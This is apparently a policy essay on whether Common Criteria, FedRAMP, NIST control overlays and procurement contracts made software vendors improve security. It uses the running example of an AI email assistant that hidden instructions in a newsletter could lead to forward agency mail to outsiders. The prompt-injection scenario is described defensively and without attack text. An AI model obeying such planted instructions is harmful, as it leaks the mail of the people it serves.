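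The laboratory sends a confidential report to the national scheme, whose staff review the work and issue the certificate. The US scheme is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency and NIST founded in 1997. Buyers can read the security target and a summary report. More than 30 countries now belong to an agreement to recognise one another's certificates, within limits. In 2006 the agreement covered only EAL1 to EAL4.

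### What the Windows 2000 certificate meant

Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. Microsoft (2002) told customers that this showed its "ongoing commitment to deliver more secure systems".

The certificate supported a narrower claim. Microsoft had the system evaluated against NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), whose first version was also called the "C2 Protection Profile", after the Orange Book class. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, quotes the profile as suitable for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection only against accidental or casual attempts to break in. Shapiro translated this into advice not to connect the computer to the internet, run email on it or install software from anyone not completely trustworthy, all of which most Windows buyers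 did.

Shapiro was also building a rival research system, and he was too hard on the laboratory. He compared EAL4 to an audit in which the accountant checks that the paperwork exists but never checks the numbers. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the laboratory, SAIC, ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and wrote its own tests where it thought Microsoft's were inadequate. The evaluation also allowed for authorised users who try to exceed their permissions. But it assumed that administrators were honest and competent, that only authorised people could physically reach the machines, and that every computer on the network was under the same management. The laboratory seems to have tested Windows seriously, but against a much weaker attacker than most customers faced.

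The certificate also covered only three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one additional fix. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* said that the recommended settings were "specifically targeted at achieving Common Criteria certification", and advised customers to test them thoroughly before use. Many customers probably never ran the certified configuration.

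Other vendors have made even more convenient assumptions. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) mention a certified network camera whose evaluation treated the network as trusted, on the grounds that attackers had no chance of connecting a malicious device to it. The email assistant's vendor could similarly write a security target that assumes all incoming mail comes from trusted senders. A laboratory could then award EAL4 without sending the assistant any hidden instructions, and the agency would learn this only by reading the assumptions.

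### Why the US abandoned assurance levels

By the late 1990s, independent researchers were regularly finding security flaws in commercial products, and Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". Some national schemes were questioning the process by 2005. The member countries eventually decided that examining a product's design documents in detail had brought no benefit.

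The US scheme replaced assurance levels with a rule called exact conformance. Every product in a category, such as network devices, has to meet the same protection profile, with nothing omitted or added. The profile comes with published tests for the laboratory to run. This gives vendors much less freedom to choose an easy target and lets buyers compare certificates within a category. In 2014 NIAP also decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited them to tests of specific features.

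The new tests are good at catching false claims. In Patel's example, a device's security target lists twelve combinations of encryption methods, but the evaluator connects to the device and finds only nine. A vendor can run the same published tests beforehand and correct the product or the claim.

The tests are less good at finding unexpected weaknesses. The evaluator checks each requirement separately, so nobody has to test how features interact. Some functions are also much easier to test than others. An evaluator can easily attack a device that accepts connections, but may have to improvise tools to test how the same device behaves when it connects to something else. The certificate doesn't show which functions were harder to test. The vulnerability analysis in these evaluations also assumes only a basic attacker, so the US gave up the option of deeper examination for results that buyers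 can compare.

Patel draws on one person's experience at one laboratory and on published records, and makes no claim about how often these problems occur. The account does show that they can occur without a dishonest vendor or a lazy evaluator.

### Did vendors develop software more carefully?

From July 2002, a federal policy required agencies to buy evaluated security products for national security systems. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that the US list of evaluated products grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 by February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. Other things may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the requirement led many vendors to submit their products for evaluation.

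GAO interviewed vendors, laboratories and officials, and sent a questionnaire to 24 agencies. NIAP officials said evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had a positive influence on how they developed software, and one of them expected the improvements to carry over to its other products. Laboratory staff had also seen vendors adopt test methods from the evaluation for their own quality checks.

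The best evidence that certification improved development comes almost entirely from people who had invested in the scheme or worked for it. GAO could not check their statements against records because NIAP had never collected data on flaws and fixes. NIAP officials said confidentiality agreements between vendors and laboratories made collecting it difficult. GAO recommended that the programme consider publishing summary figures.

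It is also unclear what the fixes were. One laboratory said that all 90 products it had evaluated had flaws in their documentation, so some of the fixes may have been corrections to manuals. A vendor that learned of a flaw in a security feature could also exclude the feature from the evaluation instead of fixing the flaw. Customers would still get the flawed feature, but the certificate would not cover it.

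Fifteen of 18 agencies reported benefits from evaluated products, most often help with purchasing decisions, but ten complained that the products on the list were not the latest versions. According to Janovsky and colleagues, an evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years. Two or three fixes seem a small benefit for that much money and time, unless the vendor also applies the lessons to its other products.

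### Do certified products have fewer exploitable flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out. They collected records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them still active, and wrote software to match the certified products with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of known flaws. When two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

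The software linked 362 certified products to at least one known flaw. About 59% of the flaws became public after the product received its certificate. The most common types of flaw, such as failures to check input properly, were similar to those in open-source software.

The researchers then used a rank correlation to test whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or milder flaws. It is zero if there is no relationship and -1 if the number or severity of flaws always falls as assurance rises. The correlation with assurance level was -0.02 for the number of flaws, which is almost zero, and -0.28 for their average severity. The results for stricter vulnerability analysis were similar, at -0.08 for number and -0.34 for severity. So products that had undergone closer scrutiny had about as many known flaws as the rest, but the flaws tended to be less serious.

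Janovsky and colleagues suggest that some requirements may prevent catastrophic bugs. That is possible, but products certified at higher levels may also be simpler or come from more careful vendors. Average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one known flaw, so this result rests on a few hundred products at most. The study also has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can help show whether more evaluation is better than less, but not whether evaluation is better than none.

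The counts are imperfect too, because the database misses some flaws and contains more entries for products that many people examine. The researchers also counted flaws in parts of a product outside the security target. A laboratory could fairly object to including those flaws, but customers who saw only the word "certified" probably wouldn't.

Vendors' handling of flaws after certification was not always reassuring. When a vendor makes small changes to a certified product, it can keep the certificate valid by issuing a maintenance update. The researchers read 25 such updates for products with known flaws. One vendor had apparently left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions so that customers would keep it switched off. Another fixed three flaws in an update three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified.

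Certification can discourage customers from installing security patches. Patel points out that a patch creates a new version, so the customer has to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that isn't certified. Maintenance updates to the certificate are supposed to solve this, but they take longer than attackers need to exploit the flaw.

### Smart cards are the best case

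Common Criteria probably works best for smart cards and the security chips in passports, identity cards and login keys. These chips have the small, well-defined job of keeping a secret key from anyone who gets hold of the chip. Their hardware does not change after manufacture. A card maker can also build on a certified chip and cite its certificate, so the laboratory doesn't have to examine everything again.

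In December 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified an Infineon security chip under EUCC, the EU's new version of Common Criteria. The certificate is at the "High" level and includes AVA_VAN.5, the strictest grade of vulnerability analysis (BSI, 2025). The assumed attacker is much stronger than the casual intruder in the Windows evaluation.

There is little direct evidence of how well certification protects users. Janovsky and colleagues searched a vulnerability database and found only two distinct flaws in certified smart cards, affecting 23 certificates. But they left smart cards out of their statistics because the industry doesn't rely on that database to report flaws, so the low number may reflect poor reporting.

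ROCA was a serious flaw in how a widely used Infineon software library generated keys. It affected Estonia's electronic identity cards, which citizens could use to vote online, and the government learned of it shortly before the 2017 municipal elections. The researchers' software linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to the products those certificates covered. Reusing a certified component saves a lot of work, but it also spreads any flaw that the first laboratory missed.

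EUCLEAK is a more recent example. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how Thomas Roche and others at the security firm NinjaLab extracted a secret key from an Infineon chip in the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts. The duration of one step in the chip's calculation depended on secret values, which an attacker could work out by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria.

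Those 80 evaluations probably involved far fewer than 80 fresh attempts to break the code. Products that share a component can rely on earlier results, and Janovsky and colleagues note that a product is usually re-evaluated by the same laboratory that evaluated it before. A buyer who saw a long record of successful evaluations would easily have overestimated how many experts had looked for this kind of flaw.

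The episode also shows a strength of the scheme, because an attacker has to get hold of the device and know how to make delicate measurements. By contrast, Patel recalls that researchers defeated a certified device for entering bank card PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and inserting a paperclip. If the flaws left in security chips mostly take specialist skills to exploit, the evaluations have probably made attacks harder, although good engineering by the chip makers could also be the reason.

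Infineon fixed EUCLEAK quickly, and YubiKeys with newer firmware are safe from it. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some other products certified by the German office apparently had the same flaw and needed updated software and a new certificate. In this case, certification gave vendors a reason to fix the flaw once it was found, although the laboratories had missed it.

Another smart card flaw, Minerva, shows that a product with certified parts can still be unsafe, and it more closely resembles the risk for companies that build on someone else's AI model. The affected card used a certified software toolkit that offered two versions of its encryption functions, a secure one and a fast one without the same protection. The card's developer probably used the fast version by mistake. An email assistant's vendor could likewise buy a well-tested model and fail to switch on its safeguards.

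### When the model changes every month

Nobody has yet found a good way to evaluate a language model under Common Criteria or EUCC. Patel points to early work on keeping certification evidence up to date for systems that learn, but considers it an open question what a certificate for such a system should claim and how a laboratory would check it.

The first difficulty is writing the requirement. An encryption product supports a fixed list of methods, which an evaluator can try one at a time, but the email assistant's vendor can't list every hidden instruction the assistant will ignore.

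Certification would also lag behind model updates. Laboratory staff told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documents before testing could begin. If the email assistant's vendor replaced the model every month, the laboratory would start work on a version about six models out of date. A certificate is meant to stay valid only through minor changes, and it would be hard to show that a retrained model differs from the old one only in minor ways.

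The certified configuration also means much less when the vendor runs the assistant on its own servers, because the agency can't install the tested version and keep it there. If it could, it would face a worse version of the patch problem, since the certified model might follow instructions in a newsletter that the latest model has been trained to ignore.

Patel discusses two alternatives. A scheme could certify the process by which the vendor produces new versions and test a few of them as samples. This would suit frequent updates, but the record of process requirements is not encouraging. Janovsky and colleagues found no sign that products with stricter requirements for fixing reported flaws had fewer or milder ones. (Vendors with a good process may simply disclose more of their flaws, so this doesn't prove that the requirement is useless.)

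The other alternative is to certify a stable core and let the rest change. For the email assistant, the core could be the ordinary software that controls what the model can do. A laboratory could test whether this software blocks mail to outside addresses until an employee approves it, whatever the model requests. The vendor could then replace the model every month without changing the certified software. A hidden instruction might still cause the model to write a misleading summary, but the model could no longer forward the agency's mail outside unless an employee approved it.

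Patel also proposes that certified devices have a command that shows whether they are still in the tested configuration. An email assistant could have a similar command that shows the current model version and active filters. The agency would then at least know when the vendor had replaced the model that its red team tested.

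## FedRAMP: did cloud authorization change vendors?

Schoemaker and Tillipman cite FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, as evidence that purchasing rules can change what vendors do. FedRAMP has got vendors to document their security and submit to outside assessment. There is much less public evidence that it made their products harder to attack. None of its current security indicators requires testing an AI model.

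### How a cloud service gets approved

In 2011 the Obama administration told agencies to use cloud services wherever a secure and affordable one existed. Agencies were vetting the same services separately and sometimes interpreting the federal requirements differently. The administration created FedRAMP so that multiple agencies could rely on one review of a service.

Suppose the email assistant's vendor runs the product on its own servers and takes the traditional route, called Rev5. Rev5 starts from a baseline, a set of controls drawn from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures. The 2023 baselines had 156 controls for low-impact systems, 323 for moderate and 410 for high, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. The vendor might have to encrypt stored mail, limit which of its staff can reach the servers, keep logs and rehearse recovery from a failure. The catalogue also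 includes penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system.

An independent assessor then checks the controls. The agency that wants the assistant reviews the results and decides whether to grant an authorization to operate. FedRAMP does a final review and lists the product in its online marketplace, where other agencies can use the same evidence for their own decisions. After approval, the vendor must keep monitoring its systems and fixing weaknesses. The requirement appeals to vendors because one reusable assessment can open much of the federal market.

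In 2026 FedRAMP started calling its own decision a "certification" instead of an "authorization" to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization to operate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). It also renamed the Low, Moderate and High levels Classes B, C and D, and added an entry-level Class A for vendors that plan to move up.

### Microsoft's government cloud

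The most detailed public account of a FedRAMP review is ProPublica's report on GCC High, a suite of Microsoft office software for sensitive government data. ProPublica used internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it. FedRAMP's reviewers began their own review that April. They asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the system encrypts data as it moves between servers, and suggested starting with just the email service. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Microsoft took months to reply, then sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data is encrypted and decrypted.

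FedRAMP's staff spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. In October 2023 the programme's interim director ended the review without granting approval. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", and its liaison with FedRAMP blamed the lack of any standard for drawing such diagrams.

A new director restarted the review in 2024. The new team finished reviewing only two of the suite's many services but found fundamental problems, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on December 26, mainly because several agencies already depended on it. The approval came with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

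FedRAMP had let agencies use the product during the review, so each new customer made it harder to refuse authorization. The marketplace label "in process" also helped Microsoft sell the product. An agency that gives its staff the email assistant while waiting for red-team results could easily find it similarly hard to reject.

Microsoft was an unusual applicant because it built its cloud services partly on decades-old code and already had customers throughout the government. A smaller vendor would probably have had to answer the questions or give up. The case also suggests, in FedRAMP's favour, that a serious review can find weaknesses if the vendor cooperates. One reviewer told Justice officials that each time the team had managed to see inside a "black box", it had found an issue. Microsoft says it "remediated findings where possible", but ProPublica doesn't report how many of these weaknesses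 the company fixed.

### Breaches and press coverage as causes

In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. FedRAMP had already authorized GCC. The White House called FedRAMP's interim director, who concluded that he had its backing to be firm with Microsoft. Within months he ended the GCC High review. The breach seems to have made FedRAMP stricter, which three years of incomplete answers had not done.

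A Microsoft spokesperson told ProPublica that redesigning its systems for security and isolating them better had been a company-wide priority since 2023. The breach is a more likely cause of that priority than a review that was making no progress, although the timing alone can't prove it.

Press coverage had the clearest effect on Microsoft's behaviour. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that the company used engineers in China to maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Microsoft then said it would stop doing so for that department, and has since ended the practice across government systems. ProPublica also found that foreign engineers had worked in GCC under the supervision of US-based "digital escorts", although FedRAMP had approved GCC for moderate-impact data. The written security plan that Microsoft gave the Justice Department for GCC High didn't mention foreign engineers. Microsoft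 says it told Justice officials about them before 2020.

These events are easier to see than the ordinary effects of authorization. If a vendor encrypted its backups in 2015 because a FedRAMP control required it, and a thief later stole them but couldn't read them, nobody would have written an article about it. A better test would compare products before and after approval, or approved products with similar unapproved ones. No public study appears to have done either.

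The number of FedRAMP authorizations doesn't show whether the approved products are more secure. FedRAMP completed a record 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025. By July 2025 it had more than doubled the previous year's total, according to GSA (2025), which runs the programme. These figures suggest that vendors want access to federal buyers and that reviews have become faster.

FedRAMP also had fewer people to check cloud services. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the programme had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. People who had worked there called it little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. Many agencies lack the staff for the thorough reviews that would make this division of labour sensible.

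Even the extent of reuse is now hard for outsiders to measure, because FedRAMP stopped showing reuse figures in its marketplace in July 2026 (FedRAMP change log, 2026).

### The 20x route

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a faster route to authorization. It opened to vendors generally in the summer of 2026 after two pilots, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

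Under 20x, vendors show that they meet a set of key security indicators instead of writing a long description of how they meet each control. The indicators are short statements that FedRAMP describes as a summary layer over the SP 800-53 controls. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 in ten groups, from staff training to recovery planning. One indicator requires vendors to keep reviewing whether their systems limit incoming and outgoing network traffic. The email assistant's vendor might run an hourly program that compares its network settings with an approved list, and share the results in a format that an agency's software can read.

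For Class C, a vendor must validate each indicator with at least two automated methods, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). From January 2027, an independent assessor must review every indicator at least once a year.

An hourly check covers the service that customers are using now, which avoids one of the main problems with Common Criteria, whose certificates often describe an old version of the product. A vendor could test an AI model in much the same way, by automatically running a few thousand attacks against each new version before release.

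The new route also lets vendors largely define and justify their own security methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. After its Moderate-level pilot, which drew 14 qualifying submissions, FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be. Two vendors could therefore meet the same indicator with tests of very different difficulty.

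FedRAMP seems to require more of some vendors than they already do. Some companies said they lacked the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded in July 2026 that companies that can't quickly fix dangerous vulnerabilities should not be allowed to sell to agencies (SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026)). It is too early to tell whether these companies will fix flaws faster or leave the federal market.

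### AI services move to the front of the queue

On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority to conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria:

1. The service has features that large organisations expect, such as single sign-on and different permissions for different roles.
2. It keeps customer data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
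3. At least five major agencies want it, or the federal council of chief information officers recommends it.
4. Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule.
5. The vendor can meet the 20x requirements within two months.

The second criterion protects against one kind of leak, in which a model trained on one agency's mail reveals that mail to another customer. None of the five criteria addresses jailbreaks or prompt injection.

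The main aim was speed. When GSA announced the track, it said the 20x pilot had cut approval times from months to a few weeks. Vendors also no longer needed an agency sponsor to enter the process, as GSA (2025) noted that December.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and the company's API platform, which lets other companies build on OpenAI's models, had received 20x authorization at the Moderate level. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that by early November, Perplexity had become the first company to earn a full Class C certification under the final 20x rules. ChatGPT still had a pilot Class C certification, Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot Class B certification, and Anthropic had begun the process.

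In its announcement, OpenAI says its security and engineering teams implemented the 20x indicators, collected evidence and went through several rounds of review. It doesn't mention any change to its models as a result.

A vendor can also add new models to a service after FedRAMP approves it. In April, agencies could use GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's approved environment. By August, they could use GPT-5.6 models through the same authorized service (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). This gives agencies better models quickly, but they would need to repeat any attack tests they had run on GPT-5.5.

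Cloud vendors often sell the government a separate version of a product, which limits how far security improvements spread to other customers. If Microsoft improves the encryption in GCC High, a dental practice using the ordinary commercial version may not benefit. OpenAI also distinguishes its FedRAMP environment from its commercial products and says it is working to narrow the gap between them.

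Hardening the model itself could still help commercial customers, but FedRAMP's requirements apply mostly to the environment around the model, and vendors can easily keep that environment separate from their commercial one.

The 20x route could reduce the need for separate government versions of products. GSA's deputy administrator said in 2025 that it was designed for companies that already use modern cloud infrastructure and follow industry best practice. A vendor that can sell its ordinary product to agencies has a good reason to make any required improvements to that product. But if the product already qualifies, the requirement may not lead to many improvements.

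### No indicator requires an attack on the model

None of the 46 indicators mentions jailbreaks, prompt injection or a test of a model's behaviour. FedRAMP's change log, which runs to November 16, 2026, has no entry for such a test either. An assessor could still try a hidden instruction during a penetration test, but a vendor could meet every indicator even if no one tried this.

Some indicators would limit the damage from the newsletter attack, though they would probably not stop it. They require vendors to keep reviewing whether each user or device can access only what it needs, and to maintain tamper-resistant logs. An assistant that can read only one employee's inbox can leak only that employee's mail, and the logs might help an investigator find out what happened.

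Class A, the entry-level class, requires even less scrutiny of the model. A vendor can base a Class A certification on an existing SOC 2 Type II report (FedRAMP, 2026), and SOC 2 doesn't require adversarial testing of the AI. An agency that sees the assistant in the federal marketplace could easily assume that someone had done this testing.

FedRAMP could do more for adversarial robustness without a new programme. One of its indicators already requires automated testing of changes throughout deployment. For services built on a language model, FedRAMP could specify that this testing includes running prompt injection attacks against each new model and reporting the attack success rate. It would also have to define the test, or vendors could pick an easy one.

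FedRAMP's indicators don't cover resistance to prompt injection, and an individual agency may have trouble requiring it on its own. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a May 2026 preview of the rules, bars agencies from placing extra security requirements on certified services unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need". Agencies may still ask general questions and seek clarification. The rule is meant to keep vendors from having to prove the same thing to many agencies, which is a reasonable goal. But an agency that asked for proof of resistance to prompt injection wouldn't be repeating anything covered by FedRAMP's indicators.

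Under that wording, an agency that wanted attacks on the email assistant to succeed less than 1% of the time would probably need a senior official's approval. GSA's AI clause lets the government run its own assessments, so the agency could perhaps measure the success rate without that approval. Requiring the vendor to meet the 1% limit would be harder. FedRAMP could remove this obstacle by stating that its certification does not cover attacks on AI models.

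### NIST's planned controls for AI

NIST is working on a series of overlays that would extend the SP 800-53 controls to such attacks. An overlay adapts the controls to a particular technology by selecting some, rewording others and adding guidance. NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 2026, when it replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the name to comply with a presidential order on terminology. The project is now called COSIS.

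NIST plans five volumes, including one on generative AI and one on AI agents (NIST, 2026). The email assistant would probably need both, since it writes summaries and can forward mail. NIST staff start with the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and match each one to controls that could prevent or detect it. They assume the organisation already meets the moderate baseline, then work out what to add for AI. Abaya, who writes for a technology consultancy, says the generative AI overlay is meant to address prompt injection.

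A January 2026 outline shows what the results might look like, although it covers only predictive AI, such as a system that screens job applicants. One control would have developers set quality metrics, which can include benchmarks for resistance to known attacks. Under the draft guidance, organisations are not expected to deploy a model that misses its metrics. For the email assistant, such a metric could be a maximum attack success rate, but each organisation would choose its own number. The control isn't in the ordinary moderate baseline, so the overlay would add a new requirement.

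Other parts would need more work to suit a language model. One suggestion in the outline is to check incoming data for system commands, much as existing tools look for SQL injection. This can work when commands have a recognisable form, but an instruction hidden in a newsletter can be an ordinary English sentence. A filter that blocked every email asking someone to forward something would block a lot of legitimate mail.

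The project is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for public comment in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target for the first two volumes to between April and June 2026. As of its October 20 update, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) still contained only the January outline. NIST intended to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it had the resources, which now looks optimistic.

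Even when finished, NIST's overlays would bind vendors only if FedRAMP or an agency made them a condition of approval, since NIST describes them as something organisations apply as needed. Once NIST has written the AI controls, FedRAMP could add them quickly in a single update, the way it changed the SP 800-53 controls linked to most of its indicators on October 13, 2026.

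## Contract terms in other software markets: what vendors did in response

A buyer can demand a better product without a certification scheme like Common Criteria or FedRAMP, either by writing the demand into its own contract or by refusing to buy until the vendor makes changes. Governments have tried this with Windows settings, access for blind employees, software development practices, contractors' networks and open-source software. In one case, pressure from US states seems to have helped change Windows for all its users. More often, vendors filled in a form and few buyers checked the answers.

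### Secure Windows for the Air Force

In the early 2000s the US Air Force had 47 separate contracts for Microsoft software and support, and its staff had set up their computers in hundreds of different ways. According to Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010), the Air Force's chief information officer, John Gilligan, found in 2002 that the service was spending more on dealing with flaws in Microsoft's software than on the software itself. NSA staff then tested the network by breaking into it. According to OSnews, Gilligan told reporters that poorly configured software had made more than two-thirds of the NSA's intrusions possible.

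Gilligan wanted Microsoft to supply Windows with secure settings already in place. SC Media's *How to cut patchwork and save a cool 100m* describes the resulting deal, which was worth roughly $500 million over several years and merged the 47 contracts into two. HP, Dell and other PC makers would deliver computers with the agreed settings, and Microsoft would test each security patch on the Air Force's configuration before releasing it. Staff had to use the standard settings to get onto the network, under a policy called "comply or do not connect".

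Experts disagreed about what counted as secure, so Gilligan asked NSA which settings would stop the most attacks (Nextgov, *Security First*, 2009). The settings had to withstand attacks by NSA's red teams and still let the Air Force's own programs run. An agency could choose the email assistant's permissions similarly, by tightening them until a red team can no longer get mail out and checking that employees can still do their jobs.

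The time to install critical patches reportedly fell from 57 days to 72 hours, and help desk calls fell by half. Nextgov reports that the project saved $100 million a year in testing and administration, whereas Zetter (2009), in *Microsoft Offers Secure Windows … But Only to the Government*, reports savings of about $100 million in contract costs. The figures seem to come mostly from Air Force officials and admirers of the project. Nextgov also reports that the settings blocked most infections from one kind of advanced attack, but gives no numbers.

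Another, simpler explanation for the faster patching is that administrators need much less time to test a patch on three or four configurations than on hundreds. The Air Force could have got much of that benefit by standardizing its own computers, even if Microsoft had changed nothing.

Accounts differ on how much pressure Microsoft needed. Nextgov reports that Microsoft's Washington staff called the request an intrusion on corporate prerogatives and held it up for nearly three years, until Gilligan met the chief executive, Steve Ballmer. But SC Media dates the talks with Ballmer from the summer of 2003, which makes a three-year delay before them unlikely. Schneier's *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force* quotes an article that says Microsoft agreed quickly. In that article, Gilligan says the company had already done preliminary work on a more secure configuration.

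Ordinary customers appear to have gained little. Zetter wrote that the Air Force's version had more than 600 locked settings and that nobody else could get it. Microsoft replied that no special version of Windows XP existed, according to the blog Grand Stream Dreams (2009). Both claims could be true, because the Air Force had the same Windows as everyone else, but with different settings. None of these accounts describes Microsoft making those settings the default for its other customers.

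The federal government then tried to copy the project. OMB told agencies to apply a standard configuration of about 300 settings to their Windows computers by February 2008, and to make sure future purchases complied. Two years after the deadline, GAO found that no agency had fully done so. Agencies had to adapt older programs that didn't work with the settings, and had trouble monitoring their machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Feds lagging on FDCC, watchdog says*. OMB had asked agencies for plans and status reports, whereas the Air Force had kept noncompliant computers off its network, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

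### Windows 95 and blind employees

Microsoft had faced a similar demand a decade earlier, and in that case the change reached other customers. Blind employees could use text-only DOS with a screen reader, a program that turns on-screen text into speech or braille, but screen readers worked badly with the icons and menus of Windows. As offices switched to Windows in the early 1990s, some blind people lost jobs or promotions.

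Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, added in 1986, required federal agencies to give employees with disabilities equivalent access to office technology. Its principal author, Lawrence Scadden, later said the drafters had been "naive" and had left out enforcement provisions. Federal buyers also couldn't verify vendors' claims. They often learned that a product was inaccessible when it reached an employee's desk, too late to change the order.

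State officials still found a way to use the law. States that took certain federal technology grants had to work towards complying with Section 508, and Massachusetts had an executive order with similar terms. *Guidance from the Graphical User Interface (GUI) Experience* (1996), by the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, describes how Microsoft's position changed. In August 1994 Microsoft employees told the council that the company didn't see itself as responsible for solving the problem. Massachusetts let it be known that a multimillion-dollar contract would fall through without significant progress by July 1995. In January 1995 a Microsoft senior vice president promised to build hooks into Windows that would let screen readers detect what was on the screen.

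Microsoft also responded to most of the advocates' later demands with promises, and it missed some of its deadlines. In November 1995 Massachusetts officials learned that a key developer job had been vacant for more than ten months, and said they would take this into account in future purchases. Within two weeks Microsoft had filled the job and added several more developers. This is the best evidence in this history that a buyer's threat changed a vendor's behavior, because the threat was specific and the response was quick.

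Microsoft's reason for making the original promise is less certain. The company was about to launch Windows 95 and was getting bad press, including a story in the Boston Globe. Many of the advocates the council interviewed thought the threatened loss of contracts was decisive, but some of them had organised those threats. The council concluded that nobody could know which factor mattered most.

Missouri went further than Massachusetts and refused to put Windows 95 on state contract. State departments could still buy it on their own, although the official in charge discouraged them. Clifft reported the refusal after the product's release, so it can't explain a promise Microsoft made in January, but it may have helped hold the company to that promise.

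Microsoft released the promised software in spring 1997, well over a year after Windows 95. Blind employees of private companies could benefit from it as much as blind state employees. According to the American Foundation for the Blind, Internet Explorer 4.0 undid much of the progress that autumn. Complaints reached Bill Gates, and version 5.0 restored access.

The email assistant's vendor could undo an improvement just as easily. Blind users noticed the problem with Internet Explorer as soon as they tried to use it, but an agency might not notice that its assistant had become easier to attack until somebody attacked it.

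### How accurate are vendors' accessibility reports?

Detailed federal accessibility standards took effect in 2001, and purchasing rules changed the same year. Vendors usually respond with a Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), a standard form on which they state how far a product meets each requirement. University librarians also ask for these forms and have compared them with the products.

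*Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (DeLancey, 2015) examined accessibility reports from 17 vendors of library databases and other online products. The vendors claimed full compliance with 64% of the requirements they considered applicable, and partial compliance with another 24%. DeLancey ran an automated scan on three pages of each product and manually checked every error it found. The scan could test 189 of the vendors' answers, and 37 of those (about 20%) were wrong. Three-quarters of the vendors said their online forms fully complied, but every product's forms had at least minor problems.

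The error rate was 20%, and 16 of the 17 reports contained at least one error. The true rate was probably higher, because the scan skipped 83 answers that only a person could check and could miss problems on other pages.

*Filling the Gap in Database Usability* (Willis and O'Reilly, 2020) describes a larger study, in which a graduate student manually tested library databases with a keyboard and a screen reader. Of 227 databases with a vendor report, only ten matched the report on every criterion. Another 138 differed on one criterion, and 79 differed on two or more. The results are not fully independent, because only about 30 vendors had supplied reports and many of the databases share a platform.

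The errors weren't necessarily deliberate. Willis and O'Reilly think many reports were out of date because vendors had since redesigned their products. Some vendors also didn't understand the questions. One vendor in DeLancey's study wrote that its forms "should" work with assistive technology, with no sign that anyone had tested them. Another refused to let the library scan its product. Librarians and purchasing staff interviewed for *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates* saw the reports as closer to marketing than to rigorous documentation. Kuehnert and colleagues found something very similar with the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets for AI.

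The requirement may still have done some good. In Willis and O'Reilly's tests, databases with a vendor report scored 74% on average, compared with 67% for those without one. But vendors that write reports may care more about accessibility or have more money to spend on it, so the study can't show that the rule improved their products. Databases with reports also did worse on some criteria, including whether a screen reader could read downloaded files.

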